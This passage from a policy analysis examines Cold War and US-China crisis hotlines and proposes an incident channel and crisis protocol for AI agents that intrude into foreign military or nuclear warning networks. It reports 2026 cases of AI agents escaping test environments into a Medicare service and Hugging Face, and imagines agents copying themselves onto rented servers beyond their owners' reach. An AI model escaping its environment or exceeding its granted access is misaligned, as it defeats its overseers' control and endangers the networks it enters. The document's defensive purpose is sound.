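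Freeman and McFarland, who study Chinese foreign policy, attribute the refusals mainly to Beijing's view of hotlines. Americans see a hotline as a way to stop a dangerous event from getting worse, but Chinese leaders think it encourages risk-taking, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. They reason that if Washington can always call afterwards, it can send more ships and aircraft close to China at less risk. In their view, rules for safe encounters also make operations that Beijing wants to end seem legitimate.

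Freeman and McFarland give further reasons. Chinese strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassurance would waste. Officials below the top leadership have little authority to speak, and talking directly with foreigners could lead to accusations of foreign influence, so they wait until the leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. China is also the weaker military power, which some Chinese scholars think makes openness more dangerous for it than it was for the Soviet Union.

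But a call in the autumn of 2020 succeeded. Chinese officials feared President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election, and Milley used the link to assure his counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland conclude that China welcomed this call because it thought an American attack might be imminent, but did not see the balloon as that kind of emergency. Unofficial contacts had also told the Pentagon beforehand what Beijing was worried about.

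The explanation about authority looks incomplete, because the same rigid hierarchy took Milley's call. A lack of authority might explain a delay in 2023, but not an outright refusal with a public reason. The reason China gave sounds more like punishment for shooting down the balloon, and the Pentagon has long complained that Beijing uses military contacts to reward and punish. Two calls are too few to separate these explanations, and both probably played a part. Beijing may therefore answer when it fears an attack and wants reassurance, and stay silent when it thinks the caller is in the wrong. If China found an American AI agent in its warning network, it would have reasons both to answer and to stay silent.

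### Why some channels stayed in use

The table sets the precedents side by side.

| Channel | Sender and receiver | Trigger | Content | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | American and Soviet, later Russian, leaders | Sender's choice | Anything urgent | Both sides used it in 1967, 1973 and other crises |
| Accident agreement, 1971 | The same governments, mainly by hotline | Nuclear accident, unidentified object or interference with warning | What happened | No well-known Article 3 notice |
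| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | The two navies | Dangerous encounter, or the date of the annual review | Complaints and explanations | Review went ahead in 1980 despite Afghanistan |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Risk reduction centres | Every planned launch of a covered missile | Date, launch area and impact area | No reported disruption |
| Cyber channel, 2013 | Risk reduction centres | Sender's choice | Inquiry about an incident | Obama sent a warning in 2016 |
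| Norwegian notice, 1995 | Norway to Russia | Planned research launch | Advance notice of the launch | Never reached radar operators |
| Indian and Pakistani military hotline, about 1971 | Directors of military operations | Sender's choice | Anything urgent | India did not use it after the 2022 accident |
| US-China defence link, 2008 | Defence ministers and senior officers | Request for a call | Conversation | Worked in 2020, refused in 2023 |

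Officials have almost nothing to decide when they send a launch notice. The planned test determines when the notice is due, the agreement specifies its content, and a duty officer can send it. They don't have to admit a mistake, and they reveal little, because the other side's satellites would detect the launch anyway. In 2022 and 2023, by contrast, a channel worked only if a senior official chose to use it at an embarrassing or angry moment. India would have had to admit a dangerous error, and Wei would have had to listen to Austin's explanation hours after an American missile had destroyed Chinese property.

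Regular practice was not enough to keep the channel working in either case. The Chinese staff answered the test calls. India and Pakistan have exchanged the locations of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, through several crises, yet India did not call Pakistan about the BrahMos missile. Practice shows that the equipment works and that someone is at the desk, but it doesn't give that person permission to discuss an accident.

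Launch notices are also an imperfect model. They may have lasted because they are easy, and they provide little evidence of whether governments would report something shameful. The naval reviews are better evidence because they dealt with accusations. Their date was fixed before anyone knew what the year's quarrels would be, so postponing a meeting took a deliberate decision, which Cifrino was able to argue against. Each navy also had complaints of its own and could hope to gain something by attending. China sees no such bargain in talks about American operations near its coast. It has refused to negotiate an agreement on the Soviet model because doing so would imply that China and the United States are adversaries.

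An annual meeting is far too slow for an intrusion discovered during a crisis, and governments could not give 24 hours' notice of an AI agent escaping control. Either event would be more like the Indian missile than a scheduled test. To report such incidents as easily as they report launches, governments would have to decide in advance what their duty officers may say, so that the officers could send a first message before their leaders had agreed on an explanation.

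Freeman and McFarland endorse a small change proposed by the scholar Christian Ruhl, a text link on which a junior official could confirm that a message had arrived without replying to it. This might help with Beijing, though not if Beijing wanted Washington to worry. The Americans would at least know that the Chinese leadership was likely to see their explanation, and no Chinese officer would have to improvise an answer.

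### What still operates in 2026

Most of the agreements between Washington and Moscow on notification and crisis communication have outlived the treaties that limited their weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, reports that Russian officials have reaffirmed their commitment to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication, which cover the main functions of the hotline and the risk reduction centres. The State Department said in 2025 that the 1988 and 1989 notification agreements would remain in force independently of New START. The 1971 agreement has no expiry date, and Russia Matters listed it as in force in January 2020.

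The Incidents at Sea agreement is also still in force, but its reviews are harder to trace. Alberque and colleagues write that the navies have met every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014. That cannot be quite right, because the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports that the pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020, and the U.S. Naval Institute has mentioned breaks of several years. The delegations met in Moscow in May 2021, nine months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is unclear whether they have met since.

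Military contacts have partly recovered. In the first days of the 2022 invasion, American and Russian forces set up a line to avoid clashes. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the US European Command announced that the two countries would restore the high-level military dialogue they suspended in 2021 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks*, 2026). The status of the 2013 cyber channel is uncertain. The centres that carried Obama's message still exchange launch notices, so the two governments could presumably revive the channel without building anything new.

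India and Pakistan still have their agreement on ballistic missile tests, though each complains that the other has failed to report some launches. China has exchanged launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement but has no such agreement with the United States. It told Washington before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024, but reportedly gave little notice before a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026. The United States has proposed that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states share launch notices and a crisis link, but said in May 2026 that the five had not reached consensus.

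The American and Chinese militaries still have the 2008 telephone link. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met his Chinese counterpart and promised new military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland called this a longstanding ritual and expected little from it. In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents, separate from the telephone link.

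## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 grew out of trade talks. Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan, and American officials proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents that affect national security. The talks did not cover American export controls on chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, 2026,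 *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, and the White House announced the result that night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
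|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The two texts are otherwise nearly identical. "Super intelligence" could refer only to the most advanced models. If an older, cheaper program got into a Chinese network, the Chinese wording would plainly cover the incident, but Washington could say the channel did not apply.

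### Whether it exists yet

It is unconfirmed whether the November exchange took place or whether the channel can carry messages yet. On 10 November, Bessent said in a speech that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel, which suggests they had not finished it. He expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had announced no separate date for the talks and had not said who would staff the channel, what they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

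The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, but mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Either government could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. It would be a poor substitute for a meeting of officials, because presidents are unlikely to settle details such as who answers the line overnight.

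### Confidence-building, not arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues for judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, by whether they reduce secrecy and make accidental escalation less likely. She does not consider them arms control, since they would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power, and they come with no verification or enforcement.

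She is right that the channel is not arms control, because it does not require either country to give up anything. That probably explains how Trump could accept it while saying that he did not want new guardrails on AI. The lack of verification would not by itself disqualify the channel, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system either, and it is still arms control because its members gave up a class of weapons.

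In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue that Washington and Beijing need regular contact, "a habit of talking", before a crisis comes (*Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The naval reviews under the Incidents at Sea agreement support their argument. But in 2023 China's defence minister refused a real call on the defence telephone link, even though the Chinese staff who ran it routinely answered test calls.

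Presidents and cabinet members are already in frequent contact. Bessent called the 2026 summits "historic in their frequency" (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). Duty officers also need practice, and test calls with no substance would give them little. A monthly drill in which one side reports an invented escape by one of its own AI systems would be better, because officers would practise admitting a mistake and their superiors would get used to letting them.

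### What would count as an incident

Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government has published a definition of "serious". In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

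Two incidents in 2026 show why it is hard to define a reportable incident. In June, an OpenAI model in an internal training and evaluation exercise entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A duty to report only harm to the other country would have covered neither incident, because neither target was Chinese. Chinese officials might still have wanted to know that American AI agents were getting out of test environments, because the next one could enter a Chinese network.

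If the two governments reported every escape, they would send many messages that required no action, and each message would tell a rival something about the weaknesses of the sender's models. A reasonable compromise is to require an urgent report when two things are true:

- An AI system has acted outside its instructions.
- It has entered, or may have entered, a government, military or infrastructure network in the other country.

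Officials could discuss other escapes at their regular meetings. The words "may have" matter because a company that loses control of an agent often will not know whose computers it has reached.

China may want a broader definition. In its account of the September summit, it spoke of jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which sounds more like deliberate acts by people than accidents. Lonergan also notes that China sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. Beijing might therefore regard an American chatbot that spread forbidden political material in China as a serious incident, while Washington would call it free speech. Defining incidents by the networks a system enters would keep that dispute out of the channel.

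Bessent's description also leaves out the country affected by an incident. If China found an unknown AI agent in a warning network, it would not know whose model it was, so it would need to ask Washington about the agent rather than report an incident involving its own model. The 1971 accident agreement between Washington and Moscow covers interference by anyone, and a channel between Washington and Beijing should let each country ask about incidents as well as report its own.

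### Who would report, and how soon

A Chinese official who wanted to report an incident would probably have to wait for approval from the top leadership, which could take days. To avoid this delay, the leaders could approve the form of the message in advance. A duty officer would fill in times and network addresses and choose from a few fixed phrases, but could not apologise, accuse anyone or promise anything. The leaders would give up very little control. China already exchanges launch notices with Russia, so it has experience with sending standard messages to a foreign military, though planned launches give its officials plenty of time to get approval.

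It also matters which office in each government receives the messages. Bessent and He negotiated the channel, but a finance ministry is an odd choice to handle a report of an intrusion into a missile-warning network. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, as well as for nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, responsibility for AI is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other offices, according to AsiaOne. A message to Washington could get lost among them, as the Norwegian notice of 1995 did inside the Russian government.

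The State Department's risk reduction centre, which already handles launch notices, would be a sensible American end for the channel. Moving the channel there would also separate it somewhat from the trade talks. China's commerce ministry said in September that it would follow up under the trade mechanism, and if the channel stays under that mechanism, a tariff dispute could interrupt it.

A full explanation can take weeks, as it did after the July break-in, so the first message would have to go out while most of the facts were missing. Preferably, it would be sent within an hour of an official learning that an AI system might have entered a covered network. Later messages could correct it.

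But a one-hour deadline for governments would do little if companies were slow. Suppose a company's engineers need six hours to realise an agent has escaped, its managers and lawyers take another 18 to decide to call the government, and the government sends its message an hour later. The other country hears after 25 hours, only one of which the deadline covered. These figures are invented, but in both of the 2026 incidents the AI was in a company's internal test, so the company was best placed to know what it had been running and why.

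Each government would therefore have to require its own companies to report to it first, as soon as they suspect an incident. Chinese companies might be just as reluctant as American ones to confess to their government. A company could also warn the victim directly, which may well be faster when the victim is an ordinary business. But if an American AI agent had entered a Chinese military network, Chinese officers could not tell from the company's call whether the US government was behind it.

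### Whether nuclear systems are covered

Neither public text mentions nuclear weapons. The term "AI incidents" is broad enough to include an intrusion into a nuclear command system, but an official who didn't want to discuss such an intrusion could say that the governments had never agreed to do so.

Two weeks before the summit, Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. If an AI system did something alarming, the government responsible could call to explain that it was an accident, that nobody had ordered it, or that officials were still investigating, so that the other side did not assume an attack. AsiaOne reports that the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, in which Jiang took part, helps inform official discussions.

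A military line would reach the officers who have to interpret the intrusion, while a message between economic officials might not reach them in time. But Beijing might not answer a military line. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, so Jiang's hotline could become part of that work. It would be safer to send the same written message to a civilian office and a military one at the same time, so that either could acknowledge it.

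Secrecy also complicates reporting. The government whose AI escaped may not know that the AI has entered the other country's nuclear network, and the other country may not want to reveal it. The channel could therefore cover all military networks, so neither side has to say which ones are nuclear. The sender could mark a message as urgent if the other side might mistake the incident for preparation for an attack.

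### A sample notification

The message below is the author's own draft, about an invented incident.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Message 1, 06:40 UTC. Urgent. Next message by 08:40 UTC, even if we have nothing new |
| What happened | At about 04:10 UTC, AI agents belonging to an American company left a test environment. At least one entered a network that may belong to a Chinese state body. We attach the network's address and the addresses the agents used |
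| Authorisation | The company did not authorise the intrusion. We have found no government order for it and are still checking |
| What has stopped | At 05:55 UTC the company shut down every agent it could find and closed their accounts |
| What we do not know | Whether copies are still running elsewhere, whether the agents changed any data, and whether the network connects to military systems |
| Request | Please confirm receipt. Please tell us if you see activity from these addresses after 05:55 UTC |

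The entry on authorisation is deliberately cautious. A duty officer would like to write that the US government was not involved in the incident, but no duty officer knows about every secret programme, and checking could take days. If a firm denial turned out to be false, China would have reason to disbelieve the next one.

The most persuasive part of the message is probably the list of addresses. Chinese investigators could compare it with their own records, and it might reveal parts of the intrusion they had not found. A government that was spying would be reluctant to send such a list because doing so would end its access. It could still give up one route to protect another, so the list is evidence of an accident but not proof.

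A government's claim that an intrusion was an accident would be less believable in a crisis than in peacetime, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose that in peacetime eight of ten intrusions are accidents and two are ordered. The responsible government always reports an accident truthfully, and it falsely claims an accident in half of the ordered cases. The victim would hear nine claims of an accident, and eight (89%) would be true. In a crisis the proportions might be reversed, with two accidents and eight ordered intrusions. The victim would then hear six claims, and only two (33%) would be true. It would help to include details that a government gives something up by revealing. If having to give up access cut the false claims from four to one, two of the remaining three claims (67%) would be true.

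### Why a government might stay silent or lie

Embarrassment is the most obvious reason to say nothing. India took two days to acknowledge its stray missile, even though Pakistan already had the wreckage. An AI intrusion leaves no wreckage, so a government may hope that nobody will notice it.

A report could also be useful to a rival. Former American officials told Chow that talks on AI safety could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing good reason to be cautious. China also complains that other countries use AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers, and it may fear that a report about a Chinese model would be used to justify restricting Chinese technology. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could hold back even those.

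The hardest case is an agent that escapes from an intelligence agency. The accident would be real, but reporting it would expose an operation that the agency wanted to hide. A government would be unlikely to admit to the whole operation, but it might agree to say "we have withdrawn this system" without explaining who ran it or why. If the US sent this message, Chinese officials would probably guess the rest, but they would know that the agent was being withdrawn from their systems.

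A government deciding whether to report an incident has to compare the damage from admitting it with the damage from being found out later. Suppose admission does 2 units of damage and discovery after silence does 10. Reporting is then better if the chance of discovery is above 20% (2 ÷ 10). If the other side responds to an honest report with sanctions and a press conference, admission might do 6 units of damage, and the government would do better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery was above 60%.

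Much therefore depends on how the receiving government behaves. It could promise to keep a prompt report confidential for a month and not to treat it as an admission of legal responsibility. Washington would find the first promise hard to keep, since Congress and the press could learn of the incident from the company. It could at least promise that its own officials would not publicise a Chinese report. The governments could also agree that if one of them failed to report an incident and it was later discovered, the failure would count as evidence of intent. That would give each government a stronger reason to report, but it would be unfair to one whose company had hidden the problem from it.

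Some incidents would be so dangerous that these costs would hardly matter. If an American agent were corrupting the data China relies on for warning of a missile attack, Washington would have an overwhelming interest in telling Beijing at once. The incentive to report is weaker when an agent seems only to have looked around a system, but those are the reports that would show whether the channel could be trusted.

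### Whether Russia could join

Russia has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads and China more than 600, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A stray AI agent in a Russian warning network would be at least as dangerous as one in a Chinese network, though Bessent presents the channel as a matter for the world's top two AI powers.

On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. It also sets no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level, so officials could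 at least raise AI incidents there.

A single channel shared by the United States, China and Russia would be hard to accept because every report would reveal a weakness to two rivals instead of one. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese command network, Beijing would probably not want Moscow to read about it. Separate links between each pair of countries would avoid this, and only three would be needed. Washington and Moscow could use their risk reduction centres, which carried cyber messages under the 2013 arrangement. China and Russia would have to decide whether they wanted their own link.

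All three could still use the same form. It would not need a definition of AI, which Russia would probably dispute, because an officer could report "software acting without human instructions" instead. A common form would also help if China traced an intruder to American computers and Washington truthfully denied responsibility. China could then send the same question to Moscow in a format the Russian duty officer already knew.

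## What a crisis protocol for an AI intrusion would require

A standard form would let governments tell each other about an intrusion, but they would still need to know what to do while waiting for an answer. A crisis protocol lists the steps each side promises in advance to take after a dangerous event during high tension. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends that nuclear-armed states begin with protocols between pairs of rivals and add AI incidents to their hotline procedures, because a treaty would take longer.

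### An imaginary first hour

In this imaginary crisis, American and Chinese warships face each other near Taiwan, and both countries have raised the readiness of their conventional forces. At a ground station that relays data from Chinese early-warning satellites, a technician sees something misusing a maintenance account. It changes its approach whenever a command fails and works faster than anyone could type, so she suspects an AI agent. Jiang (2026) warns that a cyberattack on a ground station could compromise nuclear command, which makes such a station a plausible target.

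The protocol would require her unit to tell the warning officers at once, so that they stop relying on the station. Security staff sometimes prefer to watch an intruder quietly, but meanwhile the officers might go on trusting false data. She could also be wrong. Kier, Rand and Thies (2022) note in *"Hacking" Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* that a cyberattack and a technical fault can be hard to tell apart at first.

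The staff have to isolate the intruder by minute 5. They should bring up a backup route for the satellite data, save the station's records, and only then disconnect the station. If they panic and disconnect it first, they lose part of their own warning system in the middle of a standoff, which may be what an attacker wanted.

By minute 10 the warning officers are checking the satellite data against ground radars and satellites that use a different ground station. The protocol would have them work from a list, prepared in peacetime, of sources that share neither data nor software. Without that list, they might consult a backup that the same intruder has also entered. They also have to remember that radars detect a distant launch late, so a blank radar screen at minute 10 does not rule out a launch at minute 5.

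At minute 20 a Chinese duty officer sends Washington the first message, saying that China has found an AI agent in a military network, has not decided who is responsible, and wants Washington to check its own systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's American and Russian experts wanted governments to use their cyber hotline within hours of an incident. That would be much better than India's two days of silence in 2022, but it is too slow here, because either government might have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked, according to American and Chinese experts cited by Reuters. This step is most likely to fail because the Chinese officer is still waiting for permission to send anything.

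Washington should acknowledge the message immediately and reply by minute 40, even if the reply is incomplete. In those 20 minutes it has to ask its military, its intelligence agencies and the leading AI companies whether the agent is theirs, and shut down anything that might be. An agency could keep a secret operation from the officer writing the reply, so the request has to come from someone entitled to know about all such operations.

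At minute 50, Chinese leaders decide whether to change alert levels. Under the protocol, they would not raise the nuclear alert because of the intrusion alone, and they would notify Washington before moving missiles for protection, without saying where the missiles were going. Leaders may well want to do more. Kier and colleagues, drawing on Acton's work, explain that a victim could interpret an intrusion as the first step of a nuclear attack, or fear that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate. If China then moved mobile missiles out of their bases, American satellites would detect the movement, and Washington would have to guess whether China was hiding the missiles or preparing to fire them.

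The table shows how each step changes depending on who was behind the agent. For most of the hour, nobody in Beijing knows who that was, so the protocol has to work in all three cases.

| Step | Washington ordered it | It escaped from an American company | A third party runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent probably tries to hide | The agent may make no effort to hide | The agent may carry false American clues |
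| Isolation | Its operators learn that China has found it | It may keep trying to get back in | Disconnection may be the goal |
| Checking the data | False readings may hide an attack | Any damage is probably haphazard | False readings may be an attempt to start a war |
| Contact | Washington already knows | The message may be Washington's first news of the escape | Washington is as surprised as Beijing |
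| Reply | Withdrawal, probably without a confession | Shutdown, with the company's records | A truthful denial that sounds like a lie |
| Alert decision | Danger remains after withdrawal | Danger falls once the agent stops | Both countries gain by holding still |

### A pause on automated counterattack

Defensive software might trace the agent to an American server and attack that server before anyone has looked at the evidence. American software could respond in the same way, leading to the kind of automated exchange Jiang warned about. During a pause, each side's software could still block, disconnect and delete things on its own networks, but a named official would have to approve any action on a computer elsewhere.

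The pause would also protect evidence. If the agent had escaped from a company, the server might hold records that could prove it, as well as the company's means of ordering the agent to stop. If a third party had taken over the server, China would be attacking a bystander. An agent could do more damage while an official decided what to do, but the defenders could still shut it out of their own networks automatically, so they would give up little protection. The rival could not check in advance that the rule would be followed, though it would certainly notice a violation.

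### Messages that nobody can forge

Someone who wanted a war could send a false American confession or Chinese ultimatum. Software can imitate a minister's voice, so the first messages should be in writing and carry a digital signature. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from the text, and the receiver uses a matching public key to check it. If anyone changes a word, the check fails. Each message also needs a number and a time, or a forger could copy a genuine one and send it again later.

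The two governments would have to exchange keys in person during peacetime. They should also agree on a second route for confirming the most important messages, in case the intruder has broken into the first. A signature, like the codes on an American launch order, does not show who decided to send the message, so two officers should have to sign each message together.

An intruder could also block the channel. Beijing might then take American silence for a refusal to talk. If both ends sent an automatic signal every minute during a crisis, a gap would show that the link had failed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's experts say that the existing links between risk reduction centres would not survive a nuclear crisis, and want a more robust connection between leaders.

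### A duty to stop one's own agent

Once Washington has China's message, it should have to stop any agent operating from American territory, whoever gave the order. The United States and Russia have already accepted a weaker rule, under which states should not "knowingly" let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. A government that has received a warning cannot claim it did not know. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's experts would go further by having both governments take legal action against private operations that could affect nuclear deterrence.

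An agent may have put copies of itself on rented computers in several countries, where its owner cannot reach them. The protocol should therefore require the owner, whether a government or a company, to shut down what it controls, cancel the agent's accounts and passwords, and admit what is still running. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, recommends a comparable signal that a country could use to show it has lost control of a drone. Such an admission is humiliating, but it lets the other side know that Washington did not order what the agent does next.

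A shutdown can also provide evidence of who controls the agents. Suppose Washington says it will stop a group of agents at minute 40, and the attempts to re-enter the Chinese network end then. Beijing has good reason to think that Washington could control the agents, though not that it ordered the intrusion. If the attempts continue, a third party may be responsible, some copies may have escaped everyone's control, or Washington may be lying. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says that neither government trusts the other to judge intent, which was a weakness of their 2015 agreement on commercial hacking. A shutdown at an announced time avoids that problem because Beijing can check its own network to see whether the attempts stop.

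### Technical evidence

Experts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative want governments to agree in advance on which technical details they will share, such as an intruder's methods. For ordinary malicious software, China could send a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. American investigators could then look for a match without seeing the Chinese copy.

This may not work for an AI agent, which can run on a distant computer and write new commands as it goes, leaving few files behind. Better evidence would come from comparing the company's records of what the agent sent and when with China's records of what arrived. A government could quickly forge such records with AI, so China should withhold some details and check whether the American records contain them. A forger who had never seen the intrusion would not know those details, though one who had ordered it would. Matching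 records therefore help much more to rule out a third party than to distinguish an accident from an ordered intrusion. The company's instructions to the agent would be more useful for making that distinction, but they are easier to fake.

By listing the commands it had noticed, China would also reveal which ones it had missed. The protocol could limit the first exchange to addresses, times and a few commands, and leave the rest for investigators after the crisis.

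### No nuclear use based on compromised data

The most important rule is that nobody may order a nuclear launch because of data that passed through a network with a known or suspected intruder. An example with invented numbers shows how much an intruder changes what an alarm means. Suppose that during a standoff the chance of a real attack in a given hour is 1 in 1,000, and that the satellites always detect a real attack. A healthy network gives a false alarm in 1 hour out of 100,000, while a network with an intruder gives one in 1 hour out of 100. A separate radar wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false alarms.

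| Situation when the alarm sounds | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Healthy network | 99% |
| Intruder in the network | 9% |
| Intruder in the network, and a real attack is ten times as likely | 50% |
| Intruder in the network, but the radar confirms the alarm | 99% |

The third row covers the possibility that an intrusion is itself a sign of a coming attack. Even then, the alarm has no more than an even chance of being right until another source confirms it.

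Experts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative propose a virtual centre that would collect official notices of missile and space launches, giving warning officers an outside list to compare with what they saw. Governments might later add data from their own satellites and radars, and China could join. The United States and Russia planned a similar joint centre in Moscow but never opened it, and a virtual one would avoid the disputes over taxes and liability that a building brings. Notices could help officers identify a real rocket, like the Norwegian one in 1995, but not a false signal, because a surprise attack would also be missing from the list. Live data could help more, but Beijing would hardly trust American data while it suspected an American attack.

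An enemy could also exploit the rule by planting a conspicuous intruder in every warning network, so that its victim would not be allowed to trust any of them. The victim could still retaliate after the first explosions, so the rule removes only the option to launch on warning. Losing that option matters a lot to a country that depends on missiles in silos, but much less to one with submarines at sea.

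Existing policy could allow nuclear retaliation for an intrusion. Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed nuclear use in response to an attack on critical sites if the attack would undermine the response of its nuclear forces, and Kier and colleagues read the American policy of 2018 as allowing something similar. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's experts wanted both countries to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely damage nuclear command or warning systems. The exception may help deterrence, but it preserves the threat in the case where a mistake would be most dangerous.

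### Deciding under attack

Kier and colleagues propose that the United States and Russia switch from launching on warning to "deciding under attack", an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral. The president would still choose a response before the incoming missiles landed, but could have the military carry it out only after they exploded.

On Blair's timetable, the president chooses at about minute 17 and Russian warheads begin to explode at minute 27. Under the new policy, American missiles would stay in their silos during those ten minutes. If nothing had exploded by about minute 30, the president would know that the alarm was false and could cancel the order. Even if an intruder had put false missiles on the warning screens, officials could telephone the supposed target cities to confirm that they were still standing.

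The obvious drawback is that a real attack could destroy many of the silo missiles. Kier and colleagues accept this as "a price worth paying" to make war less likely, and point out that both countries now have many harder-to-find weapons on submarines or mobile launchers. Chambers and colleagues would presumably object that the ability to launch promptly discourages an attack. In 2022 Kier and colleagues also thought the change need not involve China, because only the United States and Russia could then launch effectively on warning. That argument is weaker now that China is building up its early warning and rapid response.

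Under the proposal, the president needs a working link to the crews to cancel the order, and an attacker or intruder might have cut it. If the order stands when the link fails, a false alarm could still end in a launch, but if it lapses, an enemy could prevent retaliation by cutting the link. A reasonable compromise would let the order stand but forbid the crews to act until people at several places had confirmed nuclear explosions. This resembles Perimeter, which also waits for signs of an attack and a broken connection, but here a president would have chosen the response during that crisis, and people rather than sensors would have to confirm that the attack was real.

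### The Chicago and Rome declarations

The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), a meeting in Chicago of about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts, called on nuclear-armed states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable and whether using force is prudent. It also called for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons and for more secure communication lines between nuclear-armed states.

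The request for time fits the imaginary crisis, since Chinese leaders would need time to check whether their satellite data were sound. The two-person rule would help against a reckless or confused leader, including an American president with sole launch authority, but it would do little against corrupted data, because two people who see the same false data are likely to agree. A better version would give the second person a separate source of information.

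In July 2026, a larger assembly at the Vatican adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), usually called the Rome Declaration. It calls on states to extend decision time, lower alert levels, move away from launch on warning and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Because every government would call its own integration careful, negotiators would have to replace "reckless" with a list of forbidden functions. Neither declaration specifies how many minutes leaders should have to decide or which forces would have to change to provide them.

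The Rome text is more practical on "fail-safe reviews", in which a government examines its own nuclear systems for faults that could lead to an unauthorised or mistaken launch. The US Congress ordered one in its defence authorisation act for 2022. The European Leadership Network wants governments to repeat these reviews as they adopt AI, and to test whether anyone could corrupt the data and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. A government could start immediately, because no rival has to agree or inspect anything. The network also favours reducing the readiness of nuclear forces, which would give leaders more time than any message could. Kier and colleagues thought such a reduction very unlikely in the 2022 political climate, and relations have hardly improved since.

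### Firebreaks

The Arms Control Association has developed its idea of a firebreak since 2024, when Klare and Liang proposed one between warning systems and launch authority. In a speech to the Rome assembly, the association's director, Daryl Kimball, called for automatic "tripwires" or "firebreaks" that would stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a person approved it. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. He would also keep AI from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, or new targets after a nuclear war had begun. In a later editorial, he suggested technical talks on firebreaks among the nuclear powers, along with regular reports and independent audits.

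In the imaginary crisis, a firebreak would keep the agent from launching a missile from the ground station, but an officer who saw false missiles on the screen would still need time and a second source to check them. Participants in a workshop that FAS described worried more about AI output meant to support a rapid decision than about output people could check without time pressure.

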